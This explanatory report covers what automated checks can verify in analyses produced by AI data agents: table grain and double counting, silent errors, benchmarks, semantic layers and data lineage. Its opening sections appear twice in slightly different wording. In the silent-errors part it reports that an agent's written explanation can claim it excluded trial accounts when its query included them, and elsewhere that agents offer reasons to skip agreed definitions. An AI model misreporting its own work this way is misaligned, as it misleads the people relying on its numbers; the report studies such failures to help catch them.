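# What automated checks can and cannot verify in AI data analysis

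## What there is to verify in an AI-made analysis

Data analysis turns records of sales, patients or test scores into numbers that people act on. Analysts used to do nearly all of this work themselves. Now an employee can type a question in ordinary language and get a number, a chart and a written conclusion from an AI agent, a language model that plans steps, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues until it reports an answer. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's tool of this kind handles over 1.2 million queries a month. The person who reads the answer often could not reconstruct the computation behind it. Automated checks, which are programs and procedures that test an analysis without anyone redoing it by hand, solve part of this problem. How much they can establish depends on the kinds of errors the analysis could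 contain.

### From a question to a number

Companies keep most of their records in tables. *Concepts*, written for users of the PostgreSQL database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same columns. An orders table might have one row per order, with columns for the customer, the date and the amount. To get information from tables, a person or a program writes a query, usually in a language called SQL. The query names the tables, filters the rows and adds up or averages what remains. A join is the part of a query that matches rows in one table with rows in another, such as each order with the customer who placed it.

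A table's grain is what one of its rows represents. The Kimball Group, a data-warehousing consultancy, treats the grain as a binding contract on the whole design, and its founder found that failing to declare it was by far the most frequent error in his students' work. Grain matters because joining tables with different grains can duplicate values. Suppose an order ships in two parcels, so it has one row in the orders table and two in the shipments table. After a join, the order's amount appears on both rows, and a sum counts it twice. The database reports no error because the join is valid.

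*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that has some 70,000 datasets to choose from. It uses column names, notes by colleagues and earlier queries to find tables that might hold the answer. It then writes SQL, runs it and inspects the result. If the result has no rows, the agent looks for a bad join or filter and tries again. Finally, it writes an answer with a summary of its assumptions. If the user leaves something open and does not reply to a clarifying question, the agent fills in a default. For example, if a question about business growth gives no dates, it may use the last seven or 30 days.

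The report uses a made-up example from here on. A retailer has been running a discount code, and its marketing manager asks an agent whether the discount raised revenue per customer and whether to extend it. The agent finds tables of customers, orders, shipments and refunds, writes a query and compares some groups. It replies that revenue per customer went up, the discount worked and the retailer should extend it.

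### Seven links

That reply depends on a chain, and an error at any link can make the recommendation wrong. A metric is a quantity with a fixed rule for computing it. An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate, for a stated population and comparison.

| Link | For the retailer | What a fault looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Extend the discount or let it end | Revenue rises, but the discount gives away more profit than the extra sales bring in |
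| Question | Did the discount make customers spend more? | The agent answers whether spending rose during the discount, which a holiday could explain |
| Estimand or metric | Revenue per customer, for a stated group and period | The agent divides by customers who ordered, when the manager means everyone on the books |
| Data | Records of customers, orders and refunds | The latest refunds have not reached the table yet |
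| Query | The SQL that filters, joins and sums | The join to shipments counts split orders twice |
| Statistical method | The comparison that isolates the discount's effect | The agent compares people who used the code with people who did not, and keen shoppers use codes |
| Stated conclusion | The sentences the manager reads | The figures cover one group of customers and the text speaks of all of them |

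Using the wrong metric can reverse the answer, even if the query has no errors. If the discount draws in many first-time buyers who place small orders, revenue per buyer can fall while revenue per registered customer rises.

Researchers can find faults of this sort when they know the correct answer. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulated a New York food-delivery company with 81 million orders across 235 tables and tested 14 models on 210 tasks. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of them. Many of the failing runs used sound methods. One task, similar to the retailer's, was to build a dashboard showing whether each discount offer paid off compared with the same phone notification without the coupon, separately for members and non-members. Members whose cards fail keep their benefits for seven days and then lose them, but their contracts stay on record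 for weeks. In 24 failing runs, the agent used the contract dates to determine membership, and seven of those runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol began the same way, then found 1,057 orders that its rule assigned to members but that carried no member benefit, so it started over and got the table right.

An analysis can also fail at the decision. In another set of tasks, agents had to choose where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra estimated, with some care, where the bonuses bought the fewest hours of work, and cut there. But the company pays those bonuses to avoid costlier surge pay. Under the simulator's model of how couriers respond, the plan lost $86,281, while an even cut would have saved $0.40 million. Claude Opus 5.5 inferred the bonuses' purpose from the same prompt, and its plan saved $3.09 million. When the researchers stated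 the purpose in the prompt and mentioned that some bonuses had a comparison group, the average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7, so a good part of the failure came from information missing from the original prompt.

A simulator reflects its builders' assumptions, and Tomitsuka and colleagues do not present their scores as estimates for any real company. Their data warehouse is tidier than most, with no obsolete tables that contradict the current ones. A real retailer's data would probably offer more ways to pick the wrong record.

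Correcting one step of an analysis does not ensure that the next step is correct. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) scored causal analyses separately on whether the model named a suitable method, specified the design, produced code that ran, and recovered the target estimate. Replacing the model's design with a reference design and conventions for implementing it raised the share of runs that recovered both the estimate and its margin of error from 15.0% to 51.5%, but nearly half still failed.

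### Silent errors

Silent errors are a bigger problem than crashes, because someone notices a crash. A silent error is a wrong answer that raises no error message, looks plausible and goes into use.

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which an existing data-analysis agent had scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking result with no sign of failure. In one, the task was to set two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined them without specifying which rows matched, so the database paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned a neat table of 25 rows. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is well behind the strongest models of 2026, so I would not read 69.8% as a current rate, but the kinds of failure carry over to stronger models.

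## What there is to verify in an AI-made analysis

Analysts used to do nearly all the work of turning records of sales, patients or test scores into numbers that people act on. Now an employee can ask an AI agent a question in ordinary language and get back a number, a chart and a written conclusion. The agent is a language model that plans steps, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues until it reports an answer. Uber's tool of this kind handles over 1.2 million queries a month (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, 2026). The person who reads the answer often could not reconstruct the computation behind it. Automated checks, which are programs and procedures that test an analysis without anyone redoing it by hand, can partly make up for this. How much they can establish depends on what can go wrong in the analysis.

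### From a question to a number

Companies keep most of their records in tables. *Concepts*, written for users of the PostgreSQL database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same columns. An orders table might have one row per order, with columns for the customer, the date and the amount. To get information from tables, a person or a program writes a query, usually in SQL. The query names the tables, filters the rows and adds up or averages what remains. A join is the part of a query that matches rows in one table with rows in another, such as each order with the customer who placed it.

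A table's grain is what one of its rows stands for. The Kimball Group, a data-warehousing consultancy, treats the grain as a binding contract on the whole design. A Kimball Group teacher who had debugged thousands of students' designs found that by far the most frequent error was failing to declare the grain. Joining tables with different grains can cause double counting. Suppose an order ships in two parcels, so it has one row in the orders table and two in the shipments table. After a join, the order's amount appears twice, and a sum over the result counts the money twice. The database reports no error because the join is valid.

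*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent with some 70,000 datasets to choose from. The agent uses column names, colleagues' notes and earlier queries to find tables that might hold the answer, then writes SQL, runs it and inspects the result. If the result has no rows, it looks for a bad join or filter and tries again. It then writes an answer with a summary of its assumptions. If the user leaves something open and does not reply to a clarifying question, the agent fills in a default. For example, it may limit a question about business growth with no dates to the last seven or 30 days.

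A hypothetical retailer has been running a discount code. Its marketing manager asks an agent whether the discount raised revenue per customer and whether to extend it. The agent finds tables of customers, orders, shipments and refunds, writes a query and compares some groups. It replies that revenue per customer went up, that the discount worked and that the retailer should extend it.

### Seven links

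That reply depends on a series of linked steps, and an error in any of them can make the recommendation wrong. A metric is a quantity with a fixed rule for computing it. An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate, for a stated population and comparison.

| Link | For the retailer | What a fault looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Extend the discount or let it end | Revenue rises, but the discount gives away more profit than the extra sales bring in |
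| Question | Did the discount make customers spend more? | The agent answers whether spending rose during the discount, which a holiday could explain |
| Estimand or metric | Revenue per customer, for a stated group and period | The agent divides by customers who ordered, when the manager means everyone on the books |
| Data | Records of customers, orders and refunds | The latest refunds have not reached the table yet |
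| Query | The SQL that filters, joins and sums | The join to shipments counts split orders twice |
| Statistical method | The comparison that isolates the discount's effect | The agent compares people who used the code with people who did not, and keen shoppers use codes |
| Stated conclusion | The sentences the manager reads | The figures cover one group of customers and the text speaks of all of them |

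A faulty metric can even reverse the answer. If the discount draws in many first-time buyers who place small orders, revenue per buyer can fall while revenue per registered customer rises, even if the query for each is correct.

Researchers can find such faults when they know the truth in advance. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulated a New York food-delivery company with 81 million orders and 235 tables, and tested 14 models on 210 tasks. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of them. Many of the failing runs used sound methods. One task, similar to the retailer's, was to build a dashboard showing whether each discount offer paid off compared with the same phone notification without the coupon, separately for members and non-members. The difficulty was determining who counted as a member. Someone whose card fails loses the benefits after seven days,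 but the contract stays on record for weeks. In 24 failing runs, the agent used the contract dates to determine membership, and seven of those runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol began the same way, then found 1,057 orders that its rule assigned to members but that carried no member benefit. It started over and got the table right.

An analysis can also fail at the decision stage. In another set of tasks, models had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra carefully estimated where the bonuses bought the fewest hours of work, and cut there. But the company pays those bonuses to avoid surge pay. Under the simulator's model of how couriers respond, the plan lost $86,281, while an even cut would have saved $0.40 million. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the purpose of the bonuses from the same prompt and saved $3.09 million. Much of the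 failure came from information missing from the prompt. When the prompt stated what the bonuses were for, and that the company had withheld some of them at random, the average score across models rose from 18.5 to 61.7.

A simulator reflects its builders' assumptions, and Tomitsuka and colleagues do not present their scores as estimates for any real company. Their data warehouse is also tidier than most, with no obsolete tables that contradict the current ones. There would probably be more ways to pick the wrong record in a real retailer's data.

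Correcting one step of an analysis does not ensure that the next is correct. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) scored causal analyses separately on whether the model named a suitable method, specified the design, produced code that ran, and recovered the target estimate. Supplying a reference design and its implementation conventions raised the share of runs that recovered both the estimate and its standard error from 15.0% to 51.5%, but nearly half still failed to recover both.

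### Silent errors

A crash is better than a silent error because someone notices it. A silent error is a wrong answer that raises no error message and looks plausible, so people use it.

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which an existing data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking result with no sign of failure. One task was to set two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined them without specifying which rows matched, so the database paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned a neat table of 25 rows. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is well behind the strongest models of 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a current agent fails, though the runs are better evidence of what failure looks like.

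Yan and colleagues then built a system that compares each step with what the agent has already observed in the data. It rejects, for example, a join with no condition for pairing rows. Among delivered answers, errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while errors in choosing which data to include fell only slightly, from 17.6% to 15.6%.

The written explanation is also a weak safeguard. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) uses a question much like the retailer's, which asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. An agent can confidently name a region after using total revenue, grouping by sales office or using the calendar quarter instead of the fiscal one. It may also write in its explanation that it excluded trial accounts when its query included them.

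### Verification and validation

What a check can establish depends on what it takes as given, and measurement science distinguishes two cases, verification and validation. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines verification as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". For validation, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation* adds that those requirements must be "adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. Course slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer B. W. Boehm, summarize the difference as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

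Suppose the retailer has specified revenue after refunds, divided by the number of customers who ordered. Verifying the analysis means showing that the query computed exactly that from complete records, and that the reply reports the result faithfully. Validating it means showing that this number, compared in this way, is a sound basis for extending a discount. The same metric may suit a quarterly report but not this decision. Dutta and Moharir make the same distinction. The checks they propose cover the recorded computation and do not certify that the data suit a decision.

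### A check needs something to compare with

Every check compares an output with a reference, such as a written definition, a total from the accounts, an approved answer or a second run. The check can be no more reliable than its reference, and references often contain errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two standard tests of text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a plain question into a database query. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples whose answers were public. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the official query uses a column that includes kindergarten. After the auditors corrected 100 examples from BIRD's larger development set and re-ran 16 agents, one agent's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it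 from seventh place to first.

An automated check can mark a correct answer wrong even when its answer key is right. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions on Eurostat data. In an early run, the instructions didn't explain how to label the entries of a ranking or how to write the unit. The scoring program required specific formats for both, so it marked some answers with the right figures as wrong. The measured accuracy of the version with feedback and retries was 23.4 points higher under complete instructions.

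A faulty computation can also produce the expected value. For example, leaving out a filter doesn't change the answer if the database contains nothing the filter would remove. Dutta and Moharir ran a small model on 100 BIRD Mini-Dev questions and found that, depending on the prompt, 46% to 59% of the correct answers came from computations that failed their checks. Those percentages are based on only 20 to 24 correct answers per prompt. Jin and colleagues also found errors in about half of that benchmark's examples, so some of the computations that failed may have been sound.

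### Why software is easier to test

A programmer who needs a function that sorts names can write down a jumbled list and its sorted version before the function exists, because the requirement determines the expected result. Nobody can write down last quarter's revenue per customer in advance, because finding it means doing the analysis. Anthropic (2026), describing its own analytics agent, says there is usually one correct answer but no deterministic way to prove it. Tomitsuka and colleagues built a simulated company because, they argue, a benchmark on real data can measure only agreement with the people who wrote its answers.

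The retailer's case is even harder to verify. No table records what customers would have spent without the discount, because that never happened. The question "should we extend it?" also has no answer that a test could store. Ma and colleagues left open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?" out of their benchmark because these have no single stable true answer. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore evidence about the arithmetic in the retailer's analysis, but provides little evidence about the recommendation.

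The retailer has only partial references, each of which can check one or two links, and some take much more effort to use than others. A reviewer with a finished analysis can start with the quickest check, looking up the agreed definition of revenue per customer, which takes minutes. The reviewer can then trace the number to its source tables, test those tables and compare their totals with the accounts, try the agent on questions with known answers, and run the analysis again. Whether the manager asked the right question comes last, because judging that takes the time of someone who knows the business, and that time would be wasted if a double-counted order had already made the number wrong. For a manager who is only now commissioning the analysis, the question comes first, because no work has to be redone if it changes.

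## Checking metric definitions with a semantic layer

The quickest way to check the retailer's number is to compare the rule the agent used with the rule the company agreed on. This takes minutes if the agreed rule is written down, and a semantic layer is a place to write it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, defines a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business concepts, such as revenue, and the tables that hold the data. The layer also limits which joins and filters a query may use.

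In some semantic layers, software builds the query from the definition. In others, the definitions are a document that the language model reads before writing the query itself. A reviewer needs to know which kind the agent used, because a model can read a definition and still not follow it.

### From a definition to a query

dbt Labs makes dbt, a tool with which data teams build and document the tables in a company's data warehouse. Its semantic layer runs on an engine called MetricFlow, which builds queries from definitions. The data team first declares what each table contains. Entities are the things that the rows describe or refer to, such as orders and customers, and MetricFlow uses them to join tables. Dimensions are attributes to group or filter by, such as a date or a country. Metrics are the quantities to compute. Older definitions also had measures, which were the sums and counts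 underneath the metrics, but dbt Labs' *Migrate to the latest YAML spec* replaces them with "simple metrics" that contain the sum or count directly.

The retailer's definition of revenue could look like this:

```yaml
models:
  - name: orders
    semantic_model:
      enabled: true
    agg_time_dimension: ordered_at
    columns:
      - name: order_id
        entity:
          name: order
          type: primary
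      - name: customer_id
        entity:
          name: customer
          type: foreign
      - name: ordered_at
        granularity: day
        dimension:
          type: time
    metrics:
      - name: revenue
        type: simple
        agg: sum
        expr: amount_after_refunds
      - name: ordering_customers
        type: simple
        agg: count_distinct
        expr: customer_id
      - name: revenue_per_customer
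        type: ratio
        numerator: revenue
        denominator: ordering_customers
```

The order is the table's primary entity, so each row represents one order. The customer is a foreign entity, and the same customer can appear on many rows. Revenue is the sum of the amounts after refunds, and revenue per customer is that sum divided by the number of different customers who ordered. The manager and the agent could easily have meant different things by "per customer", but now anyone can look up the company's definition.

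When the manager asks a question, the agent reads the list of metrics and dimensions, picks the ones that seem to fit, such as revenue per customer by month, and sends their names to MetricFlow in a request. MetricFlow looks up the formulas, works out how to join the tables through the entities they share, and writes and runs the SQL, so the language model doesn't write any. The same request against the same definitions always computes the same thing, so the agent can't subtract refunds one day and leave them out the next.

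The model still has to choose a metric, partly on the basis of written descriptions. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes a similar system in which every item has a description for the model and a separate expression for the software. A vague description can lead the model to choose the wrong metric even if the expression is correct.

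### How declared grain prevents double counting

Suppose the retailer has three orders, worth €100, €60 and €40. Revenue is €200. The first order went out in two parcels, so the shipments table has four rows. An agent that joins orders to shipments before summing gets this:

| Order | Shipment | Order amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | €100 |
| A | 2 | €100 |
| B | 3 | €60 |
| C | 4 | €40 |
| **Sum** | | **€300** |

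In the semantic layer, the order is a primary entity in the orders table and a foreign entity in the shipments table, because one order can have several shipments. According to dbt Labs' *Joins*, MetricFlow doesn't permit a join from a table where the entity is primary to one where it is foreign, because one row can then turn into several. The reverse join is safe because each shipment belongs to exactly one order, so adding the order's date to each shipment doesn't duplicate any shipments.

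If the manager asks for revenue by delivery company, and only the shipments table records the delivery company, MetricFlow has no permitted path and returns an error. The manager's question is incomplete, because if two companies each delivered half of the €100 order, someone has to decide how to split the money between them.

Some questions need quantities from both tables. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a query builder that totals each quantity at its own grain and joins only the totals. It would add up the orders to get €200, count the shipments to get four, and put the two results side by side.

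All of this assumes that the declared grain is correct. Before running a query, MetricFlow checks that the tables and columns exist, that the database supports the functions and that the join path is unambiguous. Those checks wouldn't reveal that a faulty import had loaded order A twice. Ai describes declarations about how rows multiply as people's claims about the business, and notes that a single counterexample in the data can refute a claim that rows never multiply. Finding a counterexample requires a separate test of the data.

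### The dbt Labs benchmark

In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) tested whether language models answer questions more accurately through the layer than by writing SQL. Both work for dbt Labs, which sells the layer they tested, though they published the code and results. They used 11 questions about claims, policies and premiums from the ACME Insurance benchmark, which the company data.world designed to resemble a real insurer's data. Each model answered each question 20 times with each method.

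| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, SQL | Sonnet 4.6, layer | GPT-5.3 Codex, SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 that the layer could express | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| The 3 that it could not | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 11, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| All 11, after adding three tables | 90.0% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

On the original tables, the layer's 72.7% is eight questions out of 11. MetricFlow can link at most three tables in a row to reach a dimension, and the other three questions needed longer chains of joins. Codex got those three right every time when it wrote its own SQL, so a company that allowed only the layer would have lost those correct answers.

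The researchers then asked a language model to design as few extra tables as possible so that the layer could answer all 11 questions. It added three, each combining several original tables. The layer's accuracy rose to 98.2% with Sonnet and 100% with Codex. But accuracy also rose by 20 to 26 percentage points when the models wrote SQL themselves, which means that much of the benefit came from tidier tables.

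Both methods' final scores would probably be lower on questions that a data team hadn't prepared for, because the extra tables were tailored to the test questions. The researchers also gave the SQL-writing models the entire database schema, which they acknowledge isn't practical for larger datasets.

A benchmark with 11 questions also can't distinguish between good systems for long. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 for a rival company's product. The product inferred the relationships between tables from the schema and the data, without the three extra tables. Muller-Molina gives dbt's best result as 98.2%, omitting the 100% that Codex scored through the layer.

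### A correct query for the wrong metric

Ganz and Perigaud's statement that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data" is too strong as a general claim, but it is fair for the three questions the layer couldn't express. On those, the layer returned an error, where a model writing SQL would have attempted an answer.

Sonnet's 98.2% means that four of its 220 answers through the layer were wrong or missing. The article doesn't explain what happened in those runs. According to the article, a query is guaranteed to be correct if the model picks the right metric and dimensions. The two main possibilities are that the request failed with an error or that it succeeded but answered a different question, and only the first would fit the claim.

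In an earlier round of the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 87.2% and 87.5% at every level of reasoning effort on the eight questions the layer could express. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* reports five runs per question for that round, or 40 answers per setting. Missing only one question, in all five runs, would produce exactly 87.5%. If that is what happened, Opus was consistently misreading something, and extra reasoning didn't help.

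A wrong choice of metric could easily go unnoticed. SLayer, a tool that can import dbt's definitions, lists three of the benchmark's metrics: loss payments, loss reserves and total loss, which is the sum of the other two. An agent asked for the total loss on each claim could pick loss payments. MetricFlow would then compute loss payments correctly, but the result would be a plausible number that was too low for every claim with a reserve. The layer would not produce an error, because loss payments are a valid metric.

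Wrong choices can be rare when there are few options and each has a clear description. Ai tested the query builder three times on each of 38 ACME questions and recorded one refusal and no wrong answers in the 114 runs. A model writing SQL directly gave 29 wrong answers, and in another seven runs its query was faulty but happened to return the right number on that data. The comparison is weak evidence of how much the query builder itself contributed, because Ai developed the system while looking at the benchmark and gave it business definitions that the SQL-writing model lacked. Ai also says the model may still choose an interpretation that the layer permits but the user didn't intend.

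*GROUND* (2026), a study of enforced definitions, similarly found that the properties software enforced were the same across models and repeated runs. Whether a model detected that a metric had no definition, or asked for clarification, varied with the model's ability.

### Definitions that a model only reads

A company that doesn't want to set up a query engine can give the model a document of its definitions instead. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, measured how much this helps. They work for Cube, another company that sells a semantic layer. They wrote 100 questions about a Microsoft sample dataset for a fictional retailer and asked three models to answer each with a single query, with no chance to see the result and try again. Each model answered the questions once with only the database schema and once with the schema and a document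 of definitions. The paper gives the document's size as 4 KB but its length as 8,969 characters, which is closer to 9 KB.

With the document, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 46.5% to 68.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 45.5% to 68.7% for GPT-5.4. These figures cover 99 questions because one reference query was too heavy to run. The differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance, with or without the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers in both conditions, so any favoritism should largely cancel out when comparing accuracy with and without the document.

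Many of the corrected errors involved facts that no schema contains, and that a new human analyst would also get wrong until a colleague explained them. The inventory table recorded each day's total stock, and models often added the daily totals together, which gave results around 1,000 times too high. "Sales" meant online sales unless the question said otherwise. The data ended in 2009, so queries that calculated "last quarter" from today's date returned nothing.

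About 30% of the answers were still wrong with the document. Many of the missed questions required percentiles, correlations or elaborate nested queries, and a few were ambiguous. Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that a layer that builds the queries could do at least as well as the document. They didn't test one, however, and the dbt benchmark suggests a reason to doubt this, since such a layer can also fail on questions that a model could have answered by writing SQL.

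Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, more directly compared reading a rule with executing it. Ye used DABStep, a payments data benchmark where the hard part is matching each transaction to the right fee. In its data, an empty field in a fee rule means that the rule applies to every value, and a model that treats it as "unknown" gets a total that looks normal but is wrong. Ye wrote the business rules into a file that agents could consult one entry at a time. Control agents got the same tools and the same file with all the explanations deleted. Restoring the explanations raised accuracy on hard tasks by 26 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model.

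Ye also turned the rules into stored queries, which gave the right answer on all 176 tasks they covered. Agents that looked up the same rules and wrote their own SQL scored 39 percentage points lower with the weakest of the four models, but only 5 points lower with the strongest. So letting a model interpret the rules loses less accuracy as models improve. The stored queries covered just over half of the hard tasks, though, whereas a written rule can be applied to questions nobody anticipated.

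How the definitions reach the model also matters. When the fee rules were in a prompt of 24,000 characters, at most 9% of the agents' queries included all the conditions a task needed. When agents could look up the relevant rule, between 39% and 98% of queries did. However, Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which an agent that had to find equivalent knowledge with tools did no better than a model with only the schema. They give too little detail to explain the difference, but part of the reason may be that their document was much shorter than Ye's prompt.

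A reviewer therefore can't assume that a number follows a definition just because the definition is in the agent's instructions. A person or an automated check still has to compare the query with the definition.

### What worked at Anthropic

Anthropic's account of its own analytics agent is useful because the company tried several of these approaches on real business data. It is also a company describing its own product using its own tests. It attributes most wrong answers to three causes:

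- **Ambiguity.** The agent can't tell which of many similar tables or columns matches a term such as "active user".
- **Staleness.** Tables and definitions change, and the agent's information about them goes out of date.
- **Failed retrieval.** The right information exists, but the agent doesn't find it.

Without skills, Anthropic's term for folders of written instructions that the agent reads when needed, the agent never exceeded 21% accuracy on the company's test questions. With them, it consistently scored above 95% overall. The skills include an instruction to try the semantic layer first, but they also point to around 30 reference files on specific business areas, set out the steps a senior analyst would follow and require a review of the answer. The gain therefore can't be credited to the semantic layer alone, and Anthropic doesn't report how much the layer contributes by itself.

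The instructions also show how hard it can be to get an agent to use agreed definitions. Anthropic's template lists reasons agents give for skipping the semantic layer, such as needing a join, and rebuts each one. It includes an instruction to look for approved filters that define groups of customers or users, because improvised versions are the most common source of wrong answers. It also defines "last month" as the last complete calendar month.

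Anthropic let an agent search thousands of files of past SQL and confirmed that it read them before answering, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, the answer was in those files. The agent apparently failed to identify which past query applied to the new question.

Anthropic also had a language model write metric definitions from raw tables and past queries. The definitions looked plausible but carried over the ambiguities they were supposed to remove, and the agent did worse with them than with a smaller set that people had curated. This may be because past queries don't show which definition a company wants to be official. If they calculate revenue in three ways, a model can describe all three but has no basis for choosing one. Anthropic now recommends letting the model draft the documentation while a person owns each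 definition.

Two other companies have had more success with automation. Muller-Molina's system generated its descriptions of the data automatically. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* describes a layer that a language model wrote and then tuned until it scored 100% on DABStep. Both results come from benchmarks where each question has one accepted answer, and DABStep also supplies a manual that explains the rules. A model can learn a lot from a manual or from profiling the data to see how tables connect, but someone with the authority to decide has to choose between two reasonable definitions of revenue. Ye points out that the MotherDuck layer also depends on the model it was tuned for.

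### Checking a finished number against the layer

To use the layer as a check, a reviewer first finds out whether the number came through it, which Anthropic's agent states at the end of each answer. If the number did come through the layer, the reviewer compares the definition of the metric the agent chose with the question. If the agent wrote its own SQL, the reviewer can request the same metric for the same period from the layer and compare the results. With the three orders above, the difference between €300 and €200 would reveal the double counting. Matching results are weaker evidence, because a faulty query can return the same result as the correct one on a particular dataset, as in the seven runs that Ai identified.

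The comparison is harder when a company has several sets of definitions. According to TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI depends on the semantic layer*, a company with two dashboard tools already has two semantic layers to maintain, and adding an agent can require a third. In September 2025, Snowflake, Salesforce, dbt Labs and others launched Open Semantic Interchange, a shared format that would let different tools read the same definitions. The project entered the Apache Software Foundation's incubator in June 2026 as Apache Ossie. The format covers metrics, dimensions and relationships between tables. A common language for formulas and a standard way to request a metric are still only possible additions, so moving a definition to another tool doesn't yet guarantee the same calculation.

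When an answer comes through the layer, the reviewer knows that the company has one rule for the metric and that software applied it the same way for everyone who asked. This doesn't show that it was the right metric to ask for. In TechTarget's example, a company's customer count could correctly be the figure it publishes, the one it tracks internally or the number of active accounts. The retailer's layer divides revenue by the number of customers who ordered. Even if that is the official rule, the result may be a poor guide to the discount's effect, because first-time buyers with small orders can pull it down.

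The layer also doesn't check whether the data in its tables is correct. The definition of revenue adds up a column called `amount_after_refunds`, which an earlier step in the pipeline calculates. If that step stopped subtracting refunds in March, the layer would keep applying the agreed formula to the wrong amounts.

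## Tracing a number back to its sources with data lineage

To find out why `amount_after_refunds` is wrong, a reviewer needs to know which tables and calculations produced it. Data lineage records this as a graph, with datasets as the points and the transformations between them as the arrows. The reviewer can follow the arrows backward from a number to its sources, or forward from a source to everything that depends on it.

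### Lineage of tables and columns

Table-level lineage records which tables fed into which, and column-level lineage does the same for individual columns. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) counts an input column as part of an output column's lineage if changing the input could change the output's values.

Suppose two steps in the retailer's pipeline produce the orders table. The first adds up the refunds for each order, and the second subtracts them.

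```sql
CREATE TABLE refund_totals AS
SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
FROM refunds
WHERE status = 'done'
GROUP BY order_id;

CREATE TABLE orders AS
SELECT s.order_id, s.customer_id, s.ordered_at,
       s.amount - COALESCE(r.refunded, 0) AS amount_after_refunds
FROM shop_orders s
LEFT JOIN refund_totals r ON r.order_id = s.order_id;
```

`COALESCE` replaces a missing refund total with zero, because most orders have no refund. At table level, `orders` comes from `shop_orders` and `refund_totals`, which comes from `refunds`. The column-level lineage of the amounts is more detailed:

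| Column | Its values come from | It also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| `refund_totals.refunded` | `refunds.amount` | `refunds.status` (filter), `refunds.order_id` (grouping) |
| `orders.amount_after_refunds` | `shop_orders.amount`, `refund_totals.refunded` | `order_id` in both tables (join) |

The last two columns separate direct from indirect inputs, following OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet*, part of an open standard for recording lineage. A direct input supplies the value, whether copied, transformed or added up. An indirect input affects the result without supplying any of it, for example by determining which rows a filter keeps.

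### Backward from the revenue figure

The reviewer starts from the revenue metric, which sums `amount_after_refunds`. One branch of its lineage leads to the amounts that the website recorded, and the other leads through `refund_totals` to a file from the payment provider. The reviewer reads the code that produced each table and looks at some of its rows.

In `refund_totals`, the reviewer finds no refunds after March. The payment provider had started writing "completed" instead of "done", so the filter rejected every new refund. `COALESCE` then filled in zeros, which made revenue too high without raising an error. The fault is in how the pipeline handles `refunds.status`, which is an indirect input. A lineage graph that showed only direct inputs would have pointed to `refunds.amount`, where every value was correct.

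The lineage graph was also identical before and after March. Lineage shows where a number came from and what was done to it, but it can be complete even when a transformation is wrong. If a programmer had added the refunds instead of subtracting them, the graph would look the same. A reviewer can use the graph to find which code to read, but someone or something still has to judge whether that code is right.

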